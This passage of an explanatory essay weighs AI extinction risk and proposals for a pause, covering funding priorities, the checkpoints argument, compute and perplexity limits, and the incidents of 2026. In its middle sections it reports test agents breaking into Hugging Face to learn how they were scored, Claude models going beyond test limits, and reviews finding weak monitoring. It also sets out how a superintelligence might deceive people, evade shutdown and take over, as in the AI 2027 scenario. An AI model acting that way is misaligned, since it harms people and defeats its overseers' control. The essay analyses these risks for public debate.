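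Price also thinks that scientists who dismiss a danger to the species carry a heavier burden of proof than those who warn of it. The burden depends on which mistake would be worse. Hospitals accept many false alarms to avoid sending home people who are having heart attacks, while criminal courts risk acquitting the guilty because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price argues that wrongly dismissing a danger to the species would do so much harm that a scientist needs an exceptionally good case for dismissing it, and should ask how likely that case is to be wrong.

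One objection is that this would forbid almost anything. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However unlikely the promise is, the stranger can make the reward big enough to outweigh your doubts. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far larger than the tiny ones in Pascal's mugging, which is true of nearly every figure in this section.

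His argument works well for cheap precautions such as research, testing and inspections. It is less decisive for a ban, which could itself do harm. If advanced AI would prevent other disasters, as Huemer believes, stopping it could also be a fatal mistake, so the burden of proof no longer falls so heavily on one side.

### Where the next dollar does most good

The best danger to spend money on is the one that the next dollar would reduce most, which may not be the largest. How much a dollar helps depends on how tractable the problem is and how much others already spend on it. In a hypothetical example, one danger has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and an extra $100 million would lower that by a thousandth, to 0.999%. A second has only a 0.1% chance, but hardly anybody works on it, and $100 million would lower it by a fiftieth, to 0.098%. The money would do twice as much good spent on the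 smaller danger.

The MacArthur Foundation used to supply about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, but then withdrew. Ord reports that experts had to leave the field just as the danger was growing. Bringing back a few dozen experienced people could do more good than spending the same money on extra staff in a field that is already expanding.

Clean indoor air is another candidate, because filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light work against viruses nobody has seen before. They would also prevent a lot of colds and flu, so the money would not be wasted even if no terrible pandemic came.

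When the tournament's forecasters divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among these dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely. They then divided $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody had yet spent anything on these dangers. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear war and the second largest to AI. They probably thought that AI deserved less money in total than nuclear war, but that its existing funding fell further short. The tournament took place in 2022, and AI safety has more money now.

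### Dangers that affect one another

This section has so far treated AI, war and disease as separate risks, but a single disaster could fall under two of them. If a terrorist group used AI to design a virus that killed a billion people, one forecaster might count it under AI and another under pandemics. Among the experts of 2026, those who attributed most catastrophic risk to AI argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others still saw the older dangers as substantial in their own right.

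AI could make war more likely. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* dismissed fears of extinction but warned that an arms race in AI-powered weapons was increasing "the risk of catastrophic conflict". Nuclear deterrence works partly because neither side can destroy all the other's missiles in a first strike. If AI could find submarines that are now impossible to track, a government might fear losing its missiles and be tempted to launch them early. But better AI could also help officers recognise a false alarm like the one in 1983.

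War can also affect the danger from AI. In Karger's later project, the worried group said that a war between great powers before 2030 would greatly change their estimates of that danger. Governments at war would probably spend heavily on AI, as the United States did on the atomic bomb, and would have little patience for safety tests.

AI has already been useful in biology. Scientists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins when Ord wrote his book, and DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted 200 million. Such knowledge could further speed up vaccine development. The quickest vaccine had once taken ten years, but several Covid vaccines were ready within one. However, Ord expects language models to increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers remove their ability to help with it.

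The superforecasters' figures for 2100 allow a rough test of whether AI could prevent more disasters than it causes. They put the chance of a nuclear or biological catastrophe at 5.8% altogether, and of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%. To prevent as many catastrophes as it causes, AI would have to reduce the other two dangers by a little over a third, which is conceivable. But they put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 0.38%, and of nuclear war or a pandemic doing so at 0.086% altogether, so AI could not make up for its own extinction risk even by eliminating the other two.

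Ord's numbers give AI's defenders a stronger case because he puts the risk from engineered pandemics so high, but his 10% for AI is still nearly three times his total for pandemics and nuclear war. The test is crude, since the forecasters may already have allowed for AI's effects on the other dangers, and it counts no benefit except survival. But anyone who wants to build superintelligence sooner to save humanity from older dangers has to believe either that AI is much safer than these forecasters thought, or that the older dangers are much worse.

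## Whether AI systems could act against people and be stopped

According to the checkpoints argument, humanity can expect to survive AI that is far more capable than people, because AI needs people to supply its electricity, chips and repairs. People also decide which machines it controls, and they can presumably switch it off. This is the sceptics' best case because it would hold even if AI became superintelligent and had goals that conflicted with people's.

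### What AI needs from people

Three Montreal academics and a Google vice-president set out the argument most fully in *Noema* magazine in July 2023. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues find three ways that one species has wiped out another: competing with it for the same resources, hunting it, or changing the environment it depends on. They think none of these applies to current AI.

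Richards and colleagues argue that AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people provide its energy, materials, chips and cables. A superintelligence that killed everyone would soon stop working, so it would have reason to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. That would change only if machines did all the work, from mining and shipping to building power stations and chip factories. Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time, because companies have to build each robot, whereas they can copy software instantly. Each big step towards a fully automated economy would give people a chance to reconsider.

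To hunt people, AI would need weapons. If governments started to build autonomous weapons of mass destruction, Richards and colleagues would want everyone to try to stop them, whether or not a superintelligence was involved. They think a flawed, fairly stupid system could be just as dangerous if it controlled such weapons. As for the environment, AI's energy use can grow only if people build more data centres.

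All this is convincing about the present, since no AI today could outlast the people who run the power stations. It is less convincing about the future, because depending on people gives an AI a reason to delay acting against them, but doesn't necessarily give it a reason to treat them well. It would also need only a minority of humanity, including the engineers who run chip factories and the farmers, doctors and working country those engineers depend on.

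The lesson from biology is also less comforting than it looks. Richards and colleagues point out that less intelligent species have wiped out more intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, about 370 million years ago, plants spread so fast that they changed the atmosphere, which probably helped to kill three quarters of all species, even though the plants had no hostile intentions. MIRI fears that an industry expanding at machine speed could have a similar effect.

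The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the argument briefly in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), in a passage that Swoboda and colleagues quote. He imagines a "Doomsday Computer" that is malevolent, all-powerful, always on and tamperproof, and his advice is "don't build one". He is still sceptical in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), where he calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", including one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips.

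No sane engineer would build Pinker's Doomsday Computer on purpose, but a company might assemble something like it without deciding to, because it has ordinary reasons to build most of the parts. Customers want a service that is always on. An agent is more useful if it can send emails, spend money and operate machines. Security staff make systems hard to tamper with to keep out thieves. Nobody wants to buy malevolence, but the argument about misalignment is that training could produce harmful goals without anyone choosing them.

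Swoboda and colleagues list five checkpoints:

1. People decide whether to build a superintelligence.
2. They decide whether to give up control of the resources it needs.
3. They decide whether to develop a fully automated economy.
4. They decide whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
5. They can shut it down if it becomes a threat.

A disaster would require all five checkpoints to fail. If each has an 80% chance of stopping a dangerous AI, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all five fail is 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000. Someone who is only fairly confident in each checkpoint can therefore be very confident that humanity will survive.

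### Marcus's challenge

Gary Marcus would doubt the danger of human extinction even if machines wanted to take over the world, were superintelligent and couldn't be unplugged. He doesn't believe that present systems, or those coming soon, want to take over. In his article of 10 September 2026, he argues that somebody would still have to explain how motive and intelligence would lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He says he has never seen anyone who warns of extinction do this with any sophistication.

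He adds that these people are in effect imagining the greatest war in history, yet know nothing about how wars work. The complaint is fair, because better technology and planning don't always win, as the United States found after twenty years in Afghanistan. But the Americans weren't trying to kill every Afghan, and an enemy with no interest in governing the survivors would fight differently.

Marcus mainly criticises Yudkowsky and Soares's book, though he has taken it more seriously than many critics did. He finds its account of how AI would extinguish humanity unconvincing, but in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* he advised readers, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) also question Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence, and call such accounts of extinction unfalsifiable stories. These three critics are hardly neutral, since they founded Mechanize, a company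 that aims to automate the whole economy. Their business plan also shows that some people are keen to hurry through the third checkpoint.

The best-known description of human extinction by AI is the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario written by the blogger Scott Alexander and several forecasters. Pinker (2026) quotes it in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* as an example of what he finds hard to believe. In the scenario, a superintelligence behaves well until people think they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty. For about three months it covers the prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. Then, in mid-2030, it releases engineered diseases in major cities and sends drones to kill the survivors, including those in bunkers and submarines.

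The story describes a way AI could reach everyone, which was Marcus's question. It also accounts for AI's dependence on people, because the superintelligence kills them only once it has its own factories. In the story, people never use the checkpoints because everything seems to be going so well. But a story is poor evidence of how likely something is, and this one requires people to watch an AI cover whole regions with factories and do nothing effective about it. Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, so even he thinks humanity is more likely to survive.

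Advocates of a pause often reply that they needn't predict how an AI would defeat people, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to the chess program Stockfish without knowing which moves it will play. But people are sure of this because chess programs have beaten them in many games. No AI has ever fought humanity, so the analogy makes defeat easier to imagine but doesn't show that it is likely.

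Marcus is therefore right that nobody has demonstrated the last step. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likewise says the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. But Marcus sets a demanding test. A war that killed half of humanity would not meet it, yet would be the worst disaster in history. Anyone who worked out a convincing way to kill everyone would also have good reason not to publish it.

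### Why the later checkpoints might fail together

Only the first of the five checkpoints comes before anyone has built a superintelligence, and Swoboda and colleagues think the other four offer little protection. A superintelligence would be better than people at trading, persuasion and hacking, so it could earn money, talk people into building what it needed and break into weapons systems. It could also copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off.

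An off switch may be hard to use even if it works. Swoboda and colleagues note that if power grids and banks relied on an AI, shutting it down could cause widespread disruption. Similar disruption happened on a smaller scale in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounded flights and delayed operations in hospitals. A government would want to be very sure of the danger before shutting down such an AI.

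The earlier calculation is far too optimistic if the same abilities could defeat several checkpoints. Suppose the first checkpoint still works 80% of the time, but there is a 50% chance that a superintelligence could get past all four later ones. Otherwise, each of those also works 80% of the time. The chance of disaster is then about 10%, more than 300 times the earlier figure.

Richards and colleagues foresaw the objection that AI might manipulate people into building power stations or firing weapons for it. They propose training people to recognise such manipulation and developing software to counter it, as companies already do for phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing passwords). These defences would be useful anyway, because human scammers already use AI. But trained employees still fall for phishing, and an attacker may need to fool only one. Getting a power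 station built, however, would require an AI to deceive many people for years.

The reply from Swoboda and colleagues depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence, which includes being better than people at hacking and persuasion. But the definition doesn't settle whether thinking alone would be enough for such a system to act successfully against people. Pinker argues that every intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. An AI might know more chemistry than anyone alive and still not know whether a particular officer would obey a forged order.

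Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still. He sees no good reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He also argues that a model's abilities tend to improve together. Models that translate best also write better sonnets and make better political forecasts, often without special training. In 2022, language models couldn't reliably work out that two trophies plus one made three. Alexander notes that Pinker guessed at the time that later versions would keep making such mistakes, and that they soon stopped making them.

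Alexander makes the stronger case about whether AI will get cleverer, but his examples don't show how far cleverness can replace experiments, factories and time. An AI that didn't need them might get through the later checkpoints before anyone reacted. If it needed years of physical work, people would have many chances to notice.

The later checkpoints also matter because AI may for some time be more capable than it is now but short of superintelligence. A system that was very good at hacking but bad at long-term planning might well get caught. Limiting what it could access and giving staff the authority to switch it off would be worthwhile, even if these measures would fail against a much stronger system.

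### The first checkpoint

If the later checkpoints are unreliable, safety depends mostly on the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all. That checkpoint works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and everyone who could build it refrains.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that either will happen. AI models have developed abilities that their makers didn't predict. Tools for looking inside a model can produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. Research also sometimes advances in jumps, so a company could pass the point where it should have stopped before its experts agreed there was a problem.

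Something like this may already have happened with a much milder warning sign. Anthropic sets thresholds for its models' abilities, and one is meant to warn early of risks from AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, included an updated threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the update, but it can change these thresholds because it sets them itself.

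Competition makes it harder to stop even for people who see the danger. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes a plan that Alexander wants to keep as an option. As Buterin summarises it, the more responsible companies would build very powerful and dangerous AI as fast as they could, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin thinks this amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalistic race, since in both cases the people who think of themselves as the good guys speed up.

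The plan has some logic, since if somebody is going to build the technology anyway, it may be better for a careful company to build it first. But it means deliberately going through the first checkpoint and relying on the later ones, which Swoboda and colleagues consider much weaker. One supporter of the plan thinks the chance of extinction is at least one in five, so recognising the danger is evidently not enough to make people stop.

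Richards and colleagues ask why AI researchers would carry on if they really believed in the danger, rather than stop all AI research or even bomb data centres. They suspect that most researchers would reject such measures because they think extinction is a distant possibility. Most may have held that view in 2023, but fear of rivals can also keep worried researchers at work, as Coxon explained.

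"Don't build one" is also what advocates of a pause want. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the 2023 open letter was a failed attempt to use the first checkpoint. A sceptic who relies on this checkpoint therefore has to support a halt if the danger becomes real. The two sides disagree about when that would be. Richards and colleagues are confident that people "will know in advance" when extinction is becoming a more credible concern. Whether the incidents of 2026 were such warnings is now one of the main disputes between the two sides.

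### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face over several days. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, investigated what the agents did and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

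METR found that the agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring their test, rather than to steal the answers. They weren't trying to hurt Hugging Face, and they weren't motivated by hatred of people. This partly answers sceptics who ask where a dangerous motive would come from, because a wish to do well on a test was enough to lead hundreds of agents to commit a crime. But that wish is still very far from a motive for killing everyone.

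Many sceptics, including LeCun, blame careless companies. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, blames the "eccentric way" in which a few companies pursue AI, and thinks innovation could safely continue if they changed their approach. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, makes a similar argument about another incident, in which an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. He considers the danger mundane and thinks the companies' fixation on a future "machine god" makes it worse.

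Others see early signs of lost control. TheZvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, calls METR's findings "exactly what has been predicted" and writes that readers would have dismissed the same events in a short story as too obvious. He was also disappointed that OpenAI's own report on the hack contained so little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture.

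Both readings can be true, because carelessness explains the agents' escape better than it explains their teamwork. People had predicted such behaviour, but that doesn't confirm their other predictions. If the sceptics are right, incidents like this should become rare once companies run their tests properly. If such incidents continue despite well-built barriers, the other reading will be much more plausible.

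A test by Britain's AI Security Institute is useful here because a government body ran it, not a company competing with rivals. The institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models were off. People had again made it possible for the model to go beyond the test, but in the other 34 runs it stayed within the limits.

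Four other incidents support the sceptics more clearly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had mistakenly connected the tests to the real internet. A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is imaginary has made a mistake, and the people who misinformed it share the blame.

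The same incidents give less reason for confidence in the off switch, because people won't use it until they notice a problem. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August, seven months later. The company's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed it. Anthropic then searched some 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious, so such incidents seem to be rare.

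At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, held under the loaded title "Rogue AI", METR's president stressed that policymakers need facts about what people "have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). So far people have observed agents that break into computers to do better on tests, but not an AI that tried to kill people or one that could have survived for long if its makers had cut the power.

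### METR's review of Anthropic's safeguards

If AI has done little damage, that could be because companies control it well or because it isn't yet capable of more. Anthropic concluded in its August report that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. In a second METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and to a lesser extent to the company's safeguards or alignment training.

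The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it cut nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions, which makes their criticism easier to trust. However, the review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's own internal report, so the reviewers couldn't check much for themselves.

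Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. If they did have such misalignment, it thinks its precautions would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It acknowledges that models may hide their abilities better than it believes, may notice more often than it believes that they are being tested, and could suddenly develop dangerous abilities or tendencies as they grow. Any of these would make a safety test less informative.

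Much of this supports the sceptics. The reviewers agree that the risk was low, and weak monitoring is an ordinary failing that a company can fix by spending more and a regulator can punish. If people are safe because AI's capabilities are limited, those who say today's AI is too weak to threaten humanity have been right so far.

Advocates of a pause draw the opposite conclusion from the same finding, because AI companies are spending billions of dollars to remove the limits that kept the risk low. Unless safeguards improve at least as quickly as capabilities, each new model will be less safe than the last, even if its goals are no worse. Advocates also argue that a company has little reason to trust a strong model if it can't confidently rule out misalignment in a weak one.

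The second argument is a better guide to the future, because capability is changing fastest. But the review didn't find that Anthropic's models had hidden hostile goals, and weak evidence of safety isn't evidence of danger. An assessment of July 2026 models also can't establish how a superintelligence would behave, or whether people could stop it.

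## Whether a pause would help

METR's reviewers thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage. If so, slowing AI down would keep it weak for longer while researchers improve the safeguards. But a slowdown has downsides, it may not bind the developers who matter most, and it achieves little if researchers waste the time.

### The proposals of late 2026

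Amodei's plan of 12 September has three steps. First, each leading AI company would let outside evaluators work on its premises with much the same access as employees. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei compares them with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and wants them to examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models.

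Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Rivals can break competition law by agreeing to hold back their products, so the US government might have to grant them waivers, as ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) explains. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

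By 30 November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. It would also pace the most advanced AI and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

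Senator Sanders would go much further. His bill of 23 September would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The bill is unlikely to pass while Trump is president. Six days after it was unveiled, Trump promised not to "stifle" AI and signed a one-page accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but leaves the companies to police themselves.

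On 18 November Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* that Hendrycks would exempt narrow systems, such as voice models and AlphaFold. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and would use the pause to make them more secure and to help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Hendrycks used to prefer narrow technical rules, but he says the companies blocked those for years, so "a more blunt intervention" is now needed.

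OpenAI has briefly paused some of its work. In August it slowed work on Astra because of cybersecurity concerns, as Berkowitz reports, and announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

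### Companies acting alone

David Sacks tells executives who want a slowdown that they are free to slow down themselves. After the White House accord, he said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. OpenAI's pauses show that he is partly right, and Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to address safety.

But OpenAI's pauses lasted days or weeks. A company that stopped for a year could lose its customers and best researchers to a rival. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI would both rather slow down together than race, each still has a reason to race, either to take the lead if the other slows down or to avoid falling behind if it doesn't. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence". Permission to slow down doesn't free the companies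 from that race, but a rule that binds them both might.

OpenAI made a similar point in June, the day before Anthropic said the world should have the option of a temporary pause. It argued that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Sacks, by contrast, wants to leave the decision to the companies.

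### China and other rivals

Sacks puts America's lead over China at six to nine months, so a year-long pause by American companies alone could use up all of it. Anthropic, quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, similarly warns that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it only let "the least cautious actors" catch up. This is a good objection to a long American pause without any agreement abroad, but it is much weaker against a pause of a few months or one that China joins.

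One reply is to slow China down as well by denying it advanced chips. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports three bills that Amodei has endorsed for this purpose, although it calls Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate". If such controls extended the American lead to eighteen months, American companies could stop for a year and still be ahead. But the controls may also make China less willing to sign a treaty with the United States.

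Amodei thinks some agreements would be much easier to reach than others. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He compares the speed limit with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is imperfect because satellites can't photograph a better training method the way they could photograph missile silos.

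The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. This shows that bitter rivals can make such agreements when both fear the same disaster, though it doesn't make an AI treaty likely. China's leaders would have to believe that superintelligence threatened them too. If they saw it only as a weapon they could control, they would have good reason to keep developing it in secret.

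### Enforcement and surveillance

Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, told the panel on which Hendrycks spoke that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Whether he is right depends mainly on how small a training run inspectors would have to find.

A run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 8,000 H100 chips for a year if each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second. At 2025 prices the chips alone would cost roughly $250 million, and they would use as much electricity as a small town. Inspectors could find a data centre of that size without searching anybody's home. But the draft treaty on Yudkowsky and Soares's website would ban runs above 10^24 operations, a threshold that about 80 chips would reach in a year. Those chips would fit in one room, so inspectors would have to visit universities and ordinary businesses. Hodak's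 objection is therefore stronger against that treaty than against Hendrycks's pause.

Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were being used for, because a company can use the same ones to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check these disclosures. This would be more like auditing a bank than spying on a population. In the longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that basic audits would not withstand determined cheating. They estimate that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%, but this figure does not come from a trial.

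### Better algorithms

A limit on computing power may miss much of the progress it is meant to slow. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in AI's abilities. He also disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a limit at that level would not have stopped them.

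Better algorithms would also make a pause harder to enforce over time. If they cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, one that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. Inspectors would then be looking for a single room instead of a large data centre. backslashN (2026) worries in *backslashN's Shortform* that computers outside any monitoring scheme may already be powerful enough to matter.

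Supporters of compute limits reply that researchers need computing power to find better algorithms, because they have to test their ideas. Kaplan himself calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

where the two sides are proportional rather than strictly equal. Larsen and Dean would let companies spend at most 15% of their computing power on making AI more capable. In their example of a company without such a cap, the share is 64%. On Tadepalli's model, if nothing else changed, cutting 64% to 15% would slow progress to about 52% of its former speed. But a company that doubled its total computing power every year would be back where it started in about two years.

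The history of algorithms gives more reason for pessimism, because it suggests that a cap on research computing would slow progress without stopping it. Some advances required large experiments, but according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), developers with only eight H100 chips could have made about half of the advances it covers.

Governments could instead limit how good the models become, whatever method produced them. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes doing this with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so better models score lower. Developers would agree not to go below a set score until they could monitor AI's behaviour better. A model that gave every correct next token (a word or part of one) a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about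 0.69, using natural logarithms. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7, in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

The need for a limit has become more urgent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's score, where lower is better, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. An improvement of 0.05 now takes about four months, where it used to take more than two years.

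Pachocki's measure has its own problems. It covers only pretraining, as Kaplan points out, so a company could keep improving its models with reinforcement learning. Anthropic also splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's scores are misleadingly low by comparison. Companies could also cheat by making a capable model score badly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to every word containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, the worst possible score.

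Larsen and colleagues worry more about what they call overhang. While a limit holds, researchers can keep discovering better methods without using them. When the limit ends, or somebody breaks it or steals the methods, AI could advance suddenly and undo much of the delay. Larsen and colleagues still think Pachocki's limit would do more good than harm, but they would add a limit on research into better pretraining methods.

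### Power for the leading companies

Critics of Amodei's plan suspect that it would protect Anthropic's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it. The company in the lead has an obvious interest in asking everyone to slow down. Karpf still wants regulation, but he doesn't want Amodei to set the pace of AI development.

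A pause limited to the biggest training runs would help companies behind the leaders, because they could keep improving until they reached the limit. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped for a year, a competitor nine months behind could catch up. Limiting every company to the same rate of progress would be more likely to preserve the leaders' advantage.

The leading companies could also make more money during a slowdown. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, so a company would have more to sell while spending less on research. That is a good reason not to let companies write the terms of a slowdown, though it doesn't make the slowdown a bad idea.

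### Delayed benefits

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, even a short delay would mean that some people die of diseases AI could have cured.

Hendrycks's exemption for narrow systems would lessen this drawback, since scientists could keep using and improving programs like AlphaFold. He also says that the leading companies other than Google have few people working on healthcare, and some have one or none, because they earn their money from coding. But general models may help medicine indirectly by making every scientist more productive, and a pause would delay that.

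The trade-off can be put into numbers. Take a one-year pause and count only the lives of people now alive. There are about 8 billion of them, and about 60 million people die each year. Suppose that a year's earlier AI progress would avert a tenth of one year's deaths, or 6 million. The pause breaks even when it cuts the risk of extinction by an amount *r* such that

*r* × 8 billion = 6 million

which gives *r* = 0.00075, or 0.075 percentage points. A pause that lowered the risk from 5% to 4.925% would save as many lives, on average, as it cost.

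Whether that is easy or impossible depends on how big the risk is to begin with. The table shows the share of the original risk that the pause would have to remove:

| Risk of extinction without a pause | If earlier AI averts 1% of a year's deaths | If it averts 10% | If it averts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (the top of LeCun's range) | 75% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.38% (the superforecasters in 2022) | 2% | 20% | 99% |
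| 10% (the low end of Hinton's range) | 0.08% | 0.75% | 3.75% |
| 50% (Irving) | 0.02% | 0.15% | 0.75% |

For Hinton or Irving, a pause is worthwhile even if it barely helps, whereas for LeCun it almost never is. People in the middle, who accept something like the superforecasters' estimate, need to know how much safer a year's delay would make AI and how many deaths the delay would cause.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two of research "could greatly reduce the risk", because researchers can now learn from how models misbehave. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently as agents. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI, he says, would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". If a one-year pause removed a tenth of a 10% risk, the benefit would be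 1 percentage point, about thirteen times the break-even figure. MIRI thinks the work could take generations, so it would expect much less from one year.

If better models teach researchers more, as Amodei argues, the best time to pause is just before AI becomes dangerous. Nobody knows when that will be, so a government that waits for that moment could wait too long.

Advocates of the normal technology view would dispute the figure of 6 million deaths. If clinical trials and hospitals limit how fast new treatments reach patients, a year's delay at the AI companies might cause far fewer. People who expect rapid cures would estimate more deaths, because a pause delays every later cure too. If AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths, delaying everything by a year would cause about 30 million deaths in total, half the number that occur in a year. Overhang would let AI catch up after the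 pause, which would reduce both the number of deaths and the extra time for safety work.

People who worry about China doubt that a pause would lower the risk. Suppose it would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points if China joined and raise it by the same amount if China didn't, because a less careful developer might then take the lead. The pause would lower the expected risk only if the chance of China joining were above 50%. These figures are invented, but they show why advocates of a pause put so much effort into a treaty.

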